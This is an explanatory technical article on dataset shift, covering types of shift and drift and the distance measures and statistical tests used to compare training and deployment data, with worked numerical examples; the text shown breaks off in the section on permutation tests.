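# Dataset shift, similarity and complexity metrics: measuring how deployment data differ from training data

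## What is dataset shift, and what does an evaluator need to know about it?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a developer used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, or a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, relies on an accuracy figure measured on different data from the data the model now processes. Statisticians and computer scientists have built many measures of this difference. An evaluator mostly wants to learn from them whether a change in the data means a change in the model's error.

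Developers usually estimate that error with a held-out test. They set aside some labelled examples, train the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the examples set aside. The result is a fair estimate for future examples only if they come from the same distribution, with the same inputs and labels turning up just as often. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. An ordinary model has no check for this and returns answers to inputs from a new distribution just as it did before, so such systems "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, *Failing Loudly*, 2018).

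The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways besides the disease. A held-out test would not have revealed the problem, since the held-out samples would have come from the same patients and students. Newer systems still face this problem. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics.

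The name "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), a book that grew out of a 2006 workshop. In the book, the term covers any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and testing.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for an input, such as an image or a patient's record, and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. It splits into factors in two ways:

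P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(x|y) is how often each input occurs among examples with a given label. The factorings P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) are equivalent, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the first is convenient when inputs cause labels and the second when labels cause inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms.

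Here, reference data means the labelled data from training or held-out testing, and deployment data means the inputs the model receives in use. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), differs between the two. The common types of shift differ in which factor of P(x, y) changes.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). Amos Storkey, in the first chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

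How this affects the error follows from the first factoring. A model's overall error is an average over inputs,

error = Σ P(x) e(x),

where e(x) is the chance that the model's answer to x is wrong. Covariate shift leaves e(x) alone and changes the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vision model misreads 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If nine in ten reference images are daytime ones, its error there is 3.8%. On an even mix of day and night the error is 11%, and on daytime images alone it is 2%. Both changes are covariate shifts, and one of them improves the model's record. Where fixed groups only change their shares like this, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the term sub-population shift.

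Storkey argues that covariate shift should make no difference to a model's predictions, because one person's risk of cancer does not depend on how many strangers smoke. This is true of a model that has P(y|x) correct everywhere, although its average error can still change because some inputs are harder to predict than others. Real models are only approximately correct. Storkey gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, which does badly over the whole range, while a line fitted only to the region where the test inputs lie does much better there. He sees the local fit as a way to save computation and not as a flaw in the principle, but an evaluator with a fixed model has to accept the straight line's errors.

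**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. In the standard example, spam becomes a larger share of the mail, but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. The filter's overall error rate changes because it is an average of the error rates for spam and legitimate mail, weighted by their shares. A filter that lets through 10% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail misclassifies 2.8% of all mail when 20% is spam, and 7.3% when 70% is spam.

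Label shift also changes P(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. Suppose that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom. If 1% of the population is ill, Bayes' rule gives a person with the symptom about an 8% chance of being ill. If 10% are ill, the chance is 50%. P(y|x) changes even though the disease and its symptoms stay the same, so a decision threshold set for the old population is wrong for the new one.

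**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input may need a different label. For example, diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over time, and Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink. *Environment and Distribution Shift* also gives an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. A previously perfect classifier would then be wrong every time, but no comparison of unlabelled inputs could detect the shift, because the distribution of inputs, P(x), would be unchanged.

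The type of shift can depend on what one takes as input and label. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes give "soda vs. pop" as an example of covariate shift. That reading is defensible if the input is the word and the label is its meaning, because only the frequency of the words differs by region. If the input is a picture of the drink and the label is its name, the relation between input and label differs by region, so the example can also be read as concept shift.

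Each of these types is an assumption the evaluator makes, and the data may not show which one is right. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, covariate shift and label shift cannot be told apart from data alone. It helps to know how the data arose, for example that diseases cause symptoms. Often more than one factor changes. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set aside cases where P(x) and P(y|x) change together, because they consider them rarer and currently impossible to solve. They cite no count to show that these cases are rarer, and Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes criticism that pure covariate or label shift is too narrow an assumption for common tasks. He studies a wider class of shifts that includes both.

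### Inputs outside the reference data

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring. Deployment data can shift within the support of the reference data or fall outside it. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls it "zoom-in" drift when the data concentrate on part of the familiar inputs, and "expansionary" drift when they extend into a region with no earlier examples.

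Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside what its developers planned for, whereas a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the support of the training distribution, but the model may not have learned it.

The distinction matters because reference labels are evidence about P(y|x) only where reference inputs exist. Outside that region, the claim that P(y|x) has stayed the same is a guess. Importance weighting, which corrects for covariate shift by weighting reference examples according to how much more or less frequent they are in deployment, also fails there, because an input that occurs in deployment but had zero probability in the reference data would need an infinite weight. Labels can also fall outside the support of the reference data, as when a new disease appears and the model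 has no category for it.

### Drift, and the trouble with the word

Drift is dataset shift that develops over time after release. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) illustrates the patterns with a woman who reads the news online. When she gets an assignment about meat prices in New Zealand, her interests change at once, which is sudden drift. Her interest in property news grows as she thinks about buying a flat, which is gradual drift. Old interests can also return, for example with the seasons.

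*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes sudden drift from longer drift by giving each drift a start point and an end point in the data stream. The distance between these points is the drift's width, which is zero for a sudden drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that, in practice, a run of small sudden changes is hard to tell from one long period of drift.

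Researchers also disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) excludes summer heat because everyone expects it, while *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) mentions the seasons as an example of recurring drift. For an evaluator, the answer depends on the reference data. December data looks like a large shift when compared with July data alone, but may not when compared with a full year of data, if the comparison accounts for the time of year.

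Papers on dataset shift use its terms inconsistently, which makes it hard to read one alongside another. Some authors use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y) over time, and others only for a change in P(y|x). Many call a change in P(x) "virtual" drift and a change in P(y|x) "real" drift, although virtual drift can also seriously harm a model's performance. Tasche's paper gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, but *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists it among the names for a change in P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who set out to clear up the confusion, found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the reverse of the usual meaning. Their own closing summary mistakenly defines label shift with P(y|x) held constant, whereas their formal definition holds P(x|y) constant. It is safest to ignore the name and check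 which distribution the author compared.

### What an evaluator has to work with, and when

| Stage | Data in hand | What the evaluator can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Labelled reference data | The model's error on the reference data |
| From the first day of use | Deployment inputs without labels, and the model's outputs on them | Differences in the inputs and in the outputs |
| Later, often for some inputs only | Deployment labels | The error in deployment, and changes in the relation of label to input |

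Some labels arrive within a day, some take years, and some never arrive. An evaluator can check a forecast of tomorrow's share price tomorrow, but must wait five years to measure the error of Storkey's cancer model directly, because it predicts an outcome five years ahead. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe credit scoring, where a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The missing labels are not a random sample, because an earlier model or loan officer decided which applicants to reject.

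In the meantime, the evaluator works with inputs and outputs. Raw inputs such as pixels are hard to compare because two photographs of the same dog may differ in nearly every pixel. Evaluators therefore often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent inputs such as images or text. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar embeddings.

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, which is the probability they assign to the label they chose. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Many models are poorly calibrated even without dataset shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention two common methods, naive Bayes and boosting, whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

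### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An evaluator can check whether the data have changed with a two-sample test, which assesses whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. The test usually gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. Rabanser and colleagues, like many others, count a p-value below 0.05 as a detection. At that threshold, a test run once a day on unchanged data would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

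Measuring how much deployment data differ from training data requires a distance between their two distributions. A p-value is a poor substitute because it depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the difference, so a trivial change can produce a tiny p-value in a large enough sample.

A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error by more than a stated tolerance, and harmless otherwise. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Without deployment labels, an evaluator has to make some assumption about P(y|x) to judge whether the error has risen.

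An evaluator needs to know why the shift happened, because the remedy depends on the cause. Hodge and colleagues list varied causes, including a loose camera mounting, a temperature module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, and a car built for American roads being driven in Britain. A wrong unit needs a one-line correction, and retraining the model on the faulty readings would only hide the error.

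Testing whether the inputs have changed does not show whether the model's error has risen. If a vision model makes more errors on night images and stops receiving them, its inputs have changed but its overall error falls. A test on the inputs also finds no change when the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, although the error of a previously perfect cat-and-dog classifier rises to 100%.

### Whole datasets and single inputs

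All four questions are about collections of data, whereas out-of-distribution detection, a neighbouring field, is about whether a single input is unusual. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method compares whole distributions and cannot decide whether a single example is in or out of distribution. They note that with only one example from deployment, the problem becomes anomaly detection.

Detectors that check single inputs and detectors that compare whole datasets can each miss what the other finds. If the share of night images rises from a tenth to a half, a detector that checks images one at a time has no basis for flagging any, because each is of a familiar kind. A single Chinese traffic sign among a million European ones barely changes any measure of the whole dataset, but it may be the one input on which a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake. An unusual input calls for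 an immediate decision, such as handing control to a person, while a shift in the whole dataset casts doubt on the model's test score and is a reason to collect new labels.

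## How is the distance between two datasets measured?

A distance between two datasets is a number that is zero when their distributions match and grows as they diverge. Statisticians have proposed many formulas for it, because two datasets can differ in many ways. One may contain more people over 60, or the same people with higher incomes, or the same drugs in different combinations. Each formula gives weight to some of these differences and ignores others, so an evaluator needs to know which ones it ignores.

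Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender sorts its applicants into four age bands.

| Age band | Reference share (q) | Deployment share (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (youngest) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 (oldest) | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The applicants have become older. How far apart the two datasets are depends on the formula.

### Comparing the share in each bin

The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** starts from the ratio p/q, which is how many times more common a band is in deployment than in the reference data. It averages the logarithm of this ratio over the deployment data:

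KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

For the age bands, KL is 0.030, which means an applicant's band is typically about 3% more probable under the deployment shares than under the reference shares. KL depends on the direction of the comparison. Here the reverse, KL(q‖p), is also 0.030 to three decimals. But if the deployment data included a fifth band with no reference applicants, KL(p‖q) would be infinite while KL(q‖p) would stay finite.

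The **population stability index (PSI)**, which banks use to monitor credit models, adds the two directions together:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

The youngest band contributes 0.029, the second nothing, the third 0.011 and the oldest 0.020, for a total of 0.060. The third and oldest bands each gained five percentage points, but the oldest contributes nearly twice as much because it started smaller, so the same gain increased its share by half, compared with a quarter for the third band.

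PSI is infinite whenever a bin has data in one dataset and none in the other, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. This happens often with continuous data. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* describes a simulation that compared 1,000 values from a bell curve with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from a bell curve of the same width, centred at the same place or further along. Software chose the bins automatically. PSI could be calculated in only 4 of 1,800 runs, because all the others had at least one empty bin. The paper's remedy is to add one imaginary example and spread it evenly over all the bins in both datasets.

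The **Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence** avoids infinite values by comparing each dataset with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The average of the two datasets has some data in every bin that either one uses, so JS never divides by zero. JS is 0.0075 for the age bands and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Two datasets with no bins in common always score this maximum, whether their contents are similar or unrelated.

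KL, PSI and JS all treat bins as unordered. Shuffling the four age bands in the same way for both datasets would change none of the three numbers. This suits categories such as occupation, but it ignores the order of values such as age or income. *The Population Accuracy Index* (Taplin and Hunt, 2019) shows the effect with ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference data. In one example the new data have spread out into the extreme bins, and in another they have moved towards the middle. PSI is about 0.25 in both, although only the spread-out data put more cases where the model had few examples to learn from.

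PSI also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the route through B. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* claims that its version of PSI obeys this rule, but the paper's own formula for bell curves contradicts the claim. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the quantity that PSI estimates is the square of the gap between their centres. A gap of 1 therefore scores 1 and a gap of 2 scores 4, which is more than two steps of 1 added together. If a population moves by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, comparing each month with the last gives 0.01 every time, while comparing the population after a year with the original reference data gives 1.44. An evaluator who only compares neighbouring months could miss the whole movement.

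### Where the PSI limits come from

Many guides say that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and that a value above 0.25 (or 0.2) signals a serious change. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and the limits of 0.10 and 0.25 to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value under 0.10 calls for no action, one between the limits calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 may mean the lender has to rebuild its model. Potgieter and colleagues observe that Lewis did not tie these numbers to a defined size of shift or to the effects of chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, similarly notes that people use the limits without reference to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

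The variant with 0.2 is also common. Minitab's statistics software documentation, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, describes two distributions as moderately different at 0.1 and severely different at 0.2. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), an experiment on monitoring tools, uses 0.2 as the "standard industry setting" without citing a source.

If the reference data are half men and half women, PSI reaches 0.25 when the split becomes about 74 to 26. If a group makes up 1% of the reference data, PSI reaches the same value when the group grows to about 11%. Depending on who defaults, one of these changes might matter a great deal to a lender and the other very little. The age-band example has a PSI of 0.060, which counts as no shift under any version of the limits, even though the share of the oldest applicants has grown by half.

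The limits also don't change with the number of examples or bins. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 borrowers in ten equal groups, the index exceeded 0.25 about 24% of the time even though the population had not changed.

Their alternative, in a version revised in December 2025, asks the lender to choose a tolerance first, such as "no group's share may move by more than five percentage points". The statistic itself is a standard one,

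Σ (p − q)²/q,

and on the age bands it comes to 0.0625, close to the PSI. The new part is the threshold, which follows from the tolerance, the sample size and the number of groups. A tolerance can also be translated into money. If each group keeps its own probability of default, the average probability of default across the portfolio cannot move by more than the tolerance times the sum of the groups' probabilities. This argument assumes covariate shift, and it fails if a recession makes every group riskier.

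*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* advises against a universal cut-off because the size of shift that matters depends on the application.

### Taking account of order

Two other measures use cumulative shares, the share of the data at or below each point on a scale. For the age bands, the cumulative shares are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00 in the reference data and 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 and 1.00 in deployment, so they differ by 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.

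The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance** is the largest gap, here 0.10:

KS = max |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) and Q(x) are the cumulative shares up to x. In plain terms, wherever the lender draws a line between "younger" and "older", the share of younger applicants differs by at most ten percentage points between the two datasets. KS needs no bins when the data are continuous, and it gives the same answer for income as for the logarithm of income. It does need an order. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of how a customer applied for credit, whether in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These four channels have no natural sequence, so there are no cumulative shares to compare.

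The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it doesn't measure how far the data have moved. If the richest 1% of customers become a hundred times richer, KS is at most 0.01.

The **Wasserstein distance** measures how far the data must move to turn one dataset's distribution into the other's. It treats each dataset as a pile of earth spread along the scale and finds the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. In the age-band example, 0.10 of the data has to leave the youngest band. Half of it travels two bands and half travels three, so the work is 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.25 of a band. On a single scale, the distance equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. In this example, it also equals the rise in the average band, from 2.00 to 2.25, because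 all the movement is in one direction.

The general definition also covers data with many features. A transport plan π gives the amount of data to move from each point x in one dataset to each point x′ in the other, and the p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p = (min over plans π of Σ π(x, x′) d(x, x′)^p)^(1/p)

where d is the distance between two points. The version with p = 1 is also known as the earth mover's distance. Finding the best plan exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of examples, so people usually settle for an approximation on large datasets.

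The Wasserstein distance is in the units of the data, which makes it easy to interpret for one feature but awkward for several. If a dataset contains income in dollars and age in years, differences in income will account for almost all of the distance unless someone rescales the features first. Outliers also have a large effect, which is useful to an evaluator who wants to catch data faults. If a software fault records 1% of ages as 999, the distance rises by about 9.5 years, while the KS statistic rises by no more than 0.01.

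### What a feature-by-feature comparison misses

Many monitoring tools compute PSI or KS separately for each feature, which misses changes that affect only how features combine. For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients take drug A and half take drug B in both the reference and deployment data. If most patients take both drugs or neither in the reference data, but most take exactly one in deployment, the per-feature metrics will show no shift.

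| | Both drugs | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Deployment | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |

Half the patients still take each drug, so PSI, KS and Wasserstein distance are all zero when computed for each drug separately. But the relation between the drugs has reversed. The model was trained on patients who take both drugs, and such patients are now rare. PSI detects the change, with a value of 3.5, when the evaluator uses the four combinations of taking or not taking each drug as bins.

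Using combinations as bins soon becomes impractical, though, because twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, and nearly all those bins would be empty. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* suggests squaring the separate scores and adding them up, but for the two drugs those scores are all zero, so their sum is too. Several measures avoid both problems by comparing whole examples.

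**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** starts from a kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2w²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width w controls. The formula, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives it, is

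MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

Here X and X′ are random examples from one dataset, Y and Y′ are random examples from the other, and E means the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each dataset and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the datasets have the same distribution, a pair from different datasets is on average as similar as a pair from the same one, and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the two drugs, with a kernel width of 1, MMD² is about 0.10.

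That guarantee applies to complete distributions. In a finite sample, some kinds of change can produce an MMD too small to distinguish from noise. MMD also has no units that a hospital manager could interpret.

The **Fréchet distance** is popular for comparing embeddings, especially of images. It summarises each dataset by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how each pair varies together. It then computes the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two bell curves with those means and covariances:

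‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far the centre has moved, and the second how much the spread and the correlations have changed. For a single feature the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For the two drugs the first term is zero, but the reversed correlation makes the second term 0.4.

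The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it misses any other difference between two datasets. If half the values in a dataset are −1 and half are +1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the same as in a standard bell curve. The Fréchet distance between the two is zero, although the first has no values between −1 and +1 and the bell curve has most of its values there. Estimating the covariances also takes a lot of data, because an embedding of 1,000 numbers has about half a million of them.

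The **domain classifier** turns the question into a prediction task. The evaluator labels every reference example 0 and every deployment example 1, trains a classifier on part of this pooled data, and measures its error on the rest. If the classifier can only guess, the datasets are indistinguishable to it. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the usual conversion into a distance, the **proxy A-distance**:

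2(1 − 2 × classifier error)

The distance runs from 0 for a classifier that is wrong half the time to 2 for one that is never wrong. In the age-band example, the best strategy is to guess "deployment" for the two oldest bands and "reference" for the youngest, while either guess is equally good for band 2. This strategy is wrong 45% of the time, so the distance is 0.2. The overlap between the datasets is the sum of the smaller share in each band, which is 0.90 here, and the error is half the overlap. du Pisanie and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap itself to bankers, because anyone can understand that 90% of the two populations coincide.

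The formula assumes equal numbers of reference and deployment examples. With nine reference examples for each deployment example, a classifier that always predicts "reference" is wrong only 10% of the time and gives a distance of 1.6, even if the data have not changed.

The result also depends on the kind of classifier. A small decision tree separates the two drug datasets with 10% error, a distance of 1.6. A logistic regression, which adds up a score for each feature, cannot separate them. Each drug is equally common in both datasets, so the regression's best fit gives every patient a 50% chance of coming from deployment. Singh uses logistic regression as the domain classifier, and a monitor built that way would not detect such a reversal.

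A strong classifier has the opposite weakness, since it can separate two sets of photographs by a timestamp in the corner and produce the maximum distance of 2, even if the timestamp is irrelevant to the model's task. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking at the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, which would quickly reveal the timestamp.

### The measures side by side

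The next table gives each measure's value for the age bands and for two smaller shifts. Both smaller shifts start with 25% of applicants in each band. One moves five percentage points from the youngest band to the next youngest, and the other moves them to the oldest. For MMD and the Fréchet distance, the bands count as the numbers 1 to 4.

| Measure | Age-band example | Five points move to the next band | Five points move to the oldest band |
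|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| JS | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| KS | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Proxy A-distance, best classifier | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein, in bands | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| MMD², kernel one band wide | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Fréchet | 0.064 | 0.005 | 0.023 |

PSI, KL, JS, KS and the proxy A-distance give the two smaller shifts the same score, but Wasserstein, MMD and Fréchet all rate the move to the oldest band as larger. Which group is right depends on the model. The two moves may have the same effect on a model that treats every band separately, but the longer move changes the predictions more in a model that multiplies age by a coefficient.

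Numbers in different rows are not comparable. For example, a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 and a PSI of 0.25 do not indicate the same amount of shift.

### How bins, kernels and embeddings change the answer

Even with a single formula, the evaluator's settings can change the result many times over.

Merging bins can only lower PSI or leave it unchanged. In the age-band example, PSI falls from 0.060 to 0.044 if the lender merges the two younger bands into one and the two older bands into another. If it instead merges every band except the oldest, PSI falls to 0.023. Finer bins raise PSI and produce more empty bins and more noise. Practitioners commonly use ten or twenty bins, mostly out of habit.

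The kernel width plays a similar role in MMD. On the age bands, MMD² is 0.015 with a kernel a tenth of a band wide, 0.017 at one band, and 0.0006 at ten bands. With the narrowest kernel, two applicants count as similar only if they are in the same band, so the order of the bands has no effect, just as it has none in PSI. With the widest, all applicants count as similar to each other, and the small remaining distance depends almost entirely on the difference in average age.

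The usual rule is to set the kernel width to the median distance between all pairs of examples. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, describe this as a safe choice in many circumstances but note that little theory explains why. Narrower kernels tend to do badly on data with many features, which is some evidence for the rule. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) points to experiments in which MMD detected a change in the mean poorly when the width grew more slowly than the square root of the number of features.

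A default kernel can fail on simple changes too. Singh raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years in a dataset of census records with 14 features. MMD with default settings almost never detected the change, while a KS test on each feature separately detected it on up to 90% of days. One likely reason is that a kernel on all 14 features dilutes a change in one of them. KS did better here because the change was in one feature's own distribution, but it would do no better than chance on the two drugs.

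With images and text, the choice of embedding may matter more than the distance formula. An embedding is a summary of an input, and different inputs can have the same summary. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct a case where the inputs shift and their summaries do not, although they expect such cases to be very rare unless someone is trying to deceive the system. A network trained to recognise animals may largely discard the background, so a move from forests to cities could leave its embeddings almost unchanged. The small measured distance would then be misleading unless the deployed model also ignores backgrounds.

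The scale of an embedding is also arbitrary. Multiplying every number in it by ten multiplies the Fréchet distance by a hundred, so distances computed with two different networks are not comparable.

For text, the measured distance depends on how the text is represented. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes vocabulary drift, a change in how often content words occur, from structural drift, a change in grammar, and semantic drift, a change in meaning. A comparison of word counts would score "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" as very different, but a comparison of embeddings probably would not, because the sentences are close in meaning. Conversely, "sick" can mean "ill" in one dataset and "excellent" in another while the word counts stay the same. The paper's measures of the three kinds of drift were only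 loosely related in its data, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50.

A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins, kernel or embedding used to compute it. To get some sense of scale, an evaluator can compute the same measure, with the same settings, between two random halves of the reference data and between pairs of past months in which the model is known to have worked well.

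### Distances that use the labels

All the measures so far compare only inputs. When both datasets have labels, a distance can also compare the labels, but it is hard to define how far apart two labels are, especially if one dataset contains cars and the other dogs.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, solve this by representing each label by the inputs that carry it. The label "dog" becomes the distribution of all the dog pictures in its dataset, and the distance between two labels is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. The distance between two labelled examples then combines the distance between the inputs with the distance between the labels:

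d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = (d(x, x′)^p + W_p(α_y, α_y′)^p)^(1/p)

where α_y is the distribution of inputs with label y. The **optimal transport dataset distance** is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving one dataset onto the other when this formula gives the cost of each move.

Labels can make the distance between two datasets positive even when their inputs are identical. For example, let p = 1 and suppose that both datasets contain four inputs, at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11. In the first, 0 and 1 have label a, and 10 and 11 have label b. In the second, 0 and 10 have label a, and 1 and 11 have label b. Any distance computed from the inputs alone is zero. The best plan leaves every input where it is, but each input shares its label with a different input in the second dataset. The label distances are 4.5 for the inputs at 0 and 11 and 5.5 for those at 1 and 10, so the dataset distance is their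 average, 5.

The formula does not use the groups' names. If the second dataset keeps the original groups and only swaps their names, so that inputs 0 and 1 are now labeled b, the distance is zero. Monitoring based on this distance would therefore miss a swap of the labels "cat" and "dog".

Ignoring category names makes sense for transfer learning, the purpose Alvarez-Melis and Fusi had in mind. In transfer learning, a developer trains a model on a large source dataset and then continues training it on a small target dataset, where it can learn new category names. The developer wants to know in advance which source will help most. In one experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used five sets of small images, four of handwritten characters and one of clothing. They trained a small network on one set, retrained its last three layers on another (the target), and recorded how much lower the error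 was than after training on the target alone. They ran each pairing ten times.

Shorter distances correlated strongly with larger benefits. The distance also correctly predicted that a set of handwritten letters would be the best source for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A person might have chosen USPS, another set of digits. The correlation held when the source images were rotated or cropped, and in a larger test with colour photographs.

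They also tested text datasets of news, encyclopaedia entries, reviews and questions, keeping only 100 examples per label in the target. The distance again correlated with the result. But in many cases, training on a source dataset first made the model much worse than starting directly from the general-purpose language model, so choosing the nearest source partly served to limit this harm.

In the worst case, the time needed to compare the labels exactly grows with the fifth power of the number of examples. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore treat each label's inputs as a bell curve and use the formula behind the Fréchet distance, which gives a value that is never above the exact one. The main transport problem must still be solved, and *Flowing Datasets with Wasserstein over Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2025) reports that solving it exactly takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the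 total number of examples. The paper also mentions a 2025 version that projects the labelled examples onto single lines. This "sliced" approach is faster because finding the best transport plan along a line only requires sorting.

In all of these experiments, the model was trained further on labelled target data before testing, so none of them measured how a fixed model's error changes in deployment. A deployed model usually gets no such retraining. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi also deliberately left the model and its loss function out of their distance. Computing this distance requires deployment labels, and an evaluator who has those labels can count the model's mistakes directly.

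## How reliably do statistical tests detect a shift?

The measured distance between two samples is rarely zero, even when they come from the same distribution. A statistical test therefore compares the measured distance with the distances that chance alone would produce. The test can still raise a false alarm or miss a real shift. How often it makes either error depends on the amount of data at least as much as on the choice of distance.

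### From a distance to a test

The test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the reference and deployment data come from the same distribution. If the p-value is below the chosen threshold, the evaluator rejects this assumption and reports a shift.

The **permutation test** gives a p-value for any distance. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 reference examples and 200 deployment examples. She computes the distance between the two sets, then pools and shuffles all 1,200 examples, treats the first 200 as the deployment data, and computes the distance again. If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to another random split. After 999 shuffles she has 1,000 distances, including the real one. If the real distance is among the ten largest, the p-value is at most 0.01. The number of shuffles determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles.

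Shuffling assumes that the examples are independent. If the deployment data contain fifty scans of one patient, shuffling will spread those scans over both sets, and the real split will look unusual even if the hospital's patient population has not changed. Data that arrive in sequence have a similar problem, because neighbouring examples resemble each other. Rabanser and colleagues left such streams as an open question.

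For binned data, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a quicker method, a simulation that repeatedly draws imaginary customers from the reference shares and computes the distance. There is also a formula for PSI. If the reference shares are known exactly and nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of deployment examples and B is the number of bins.

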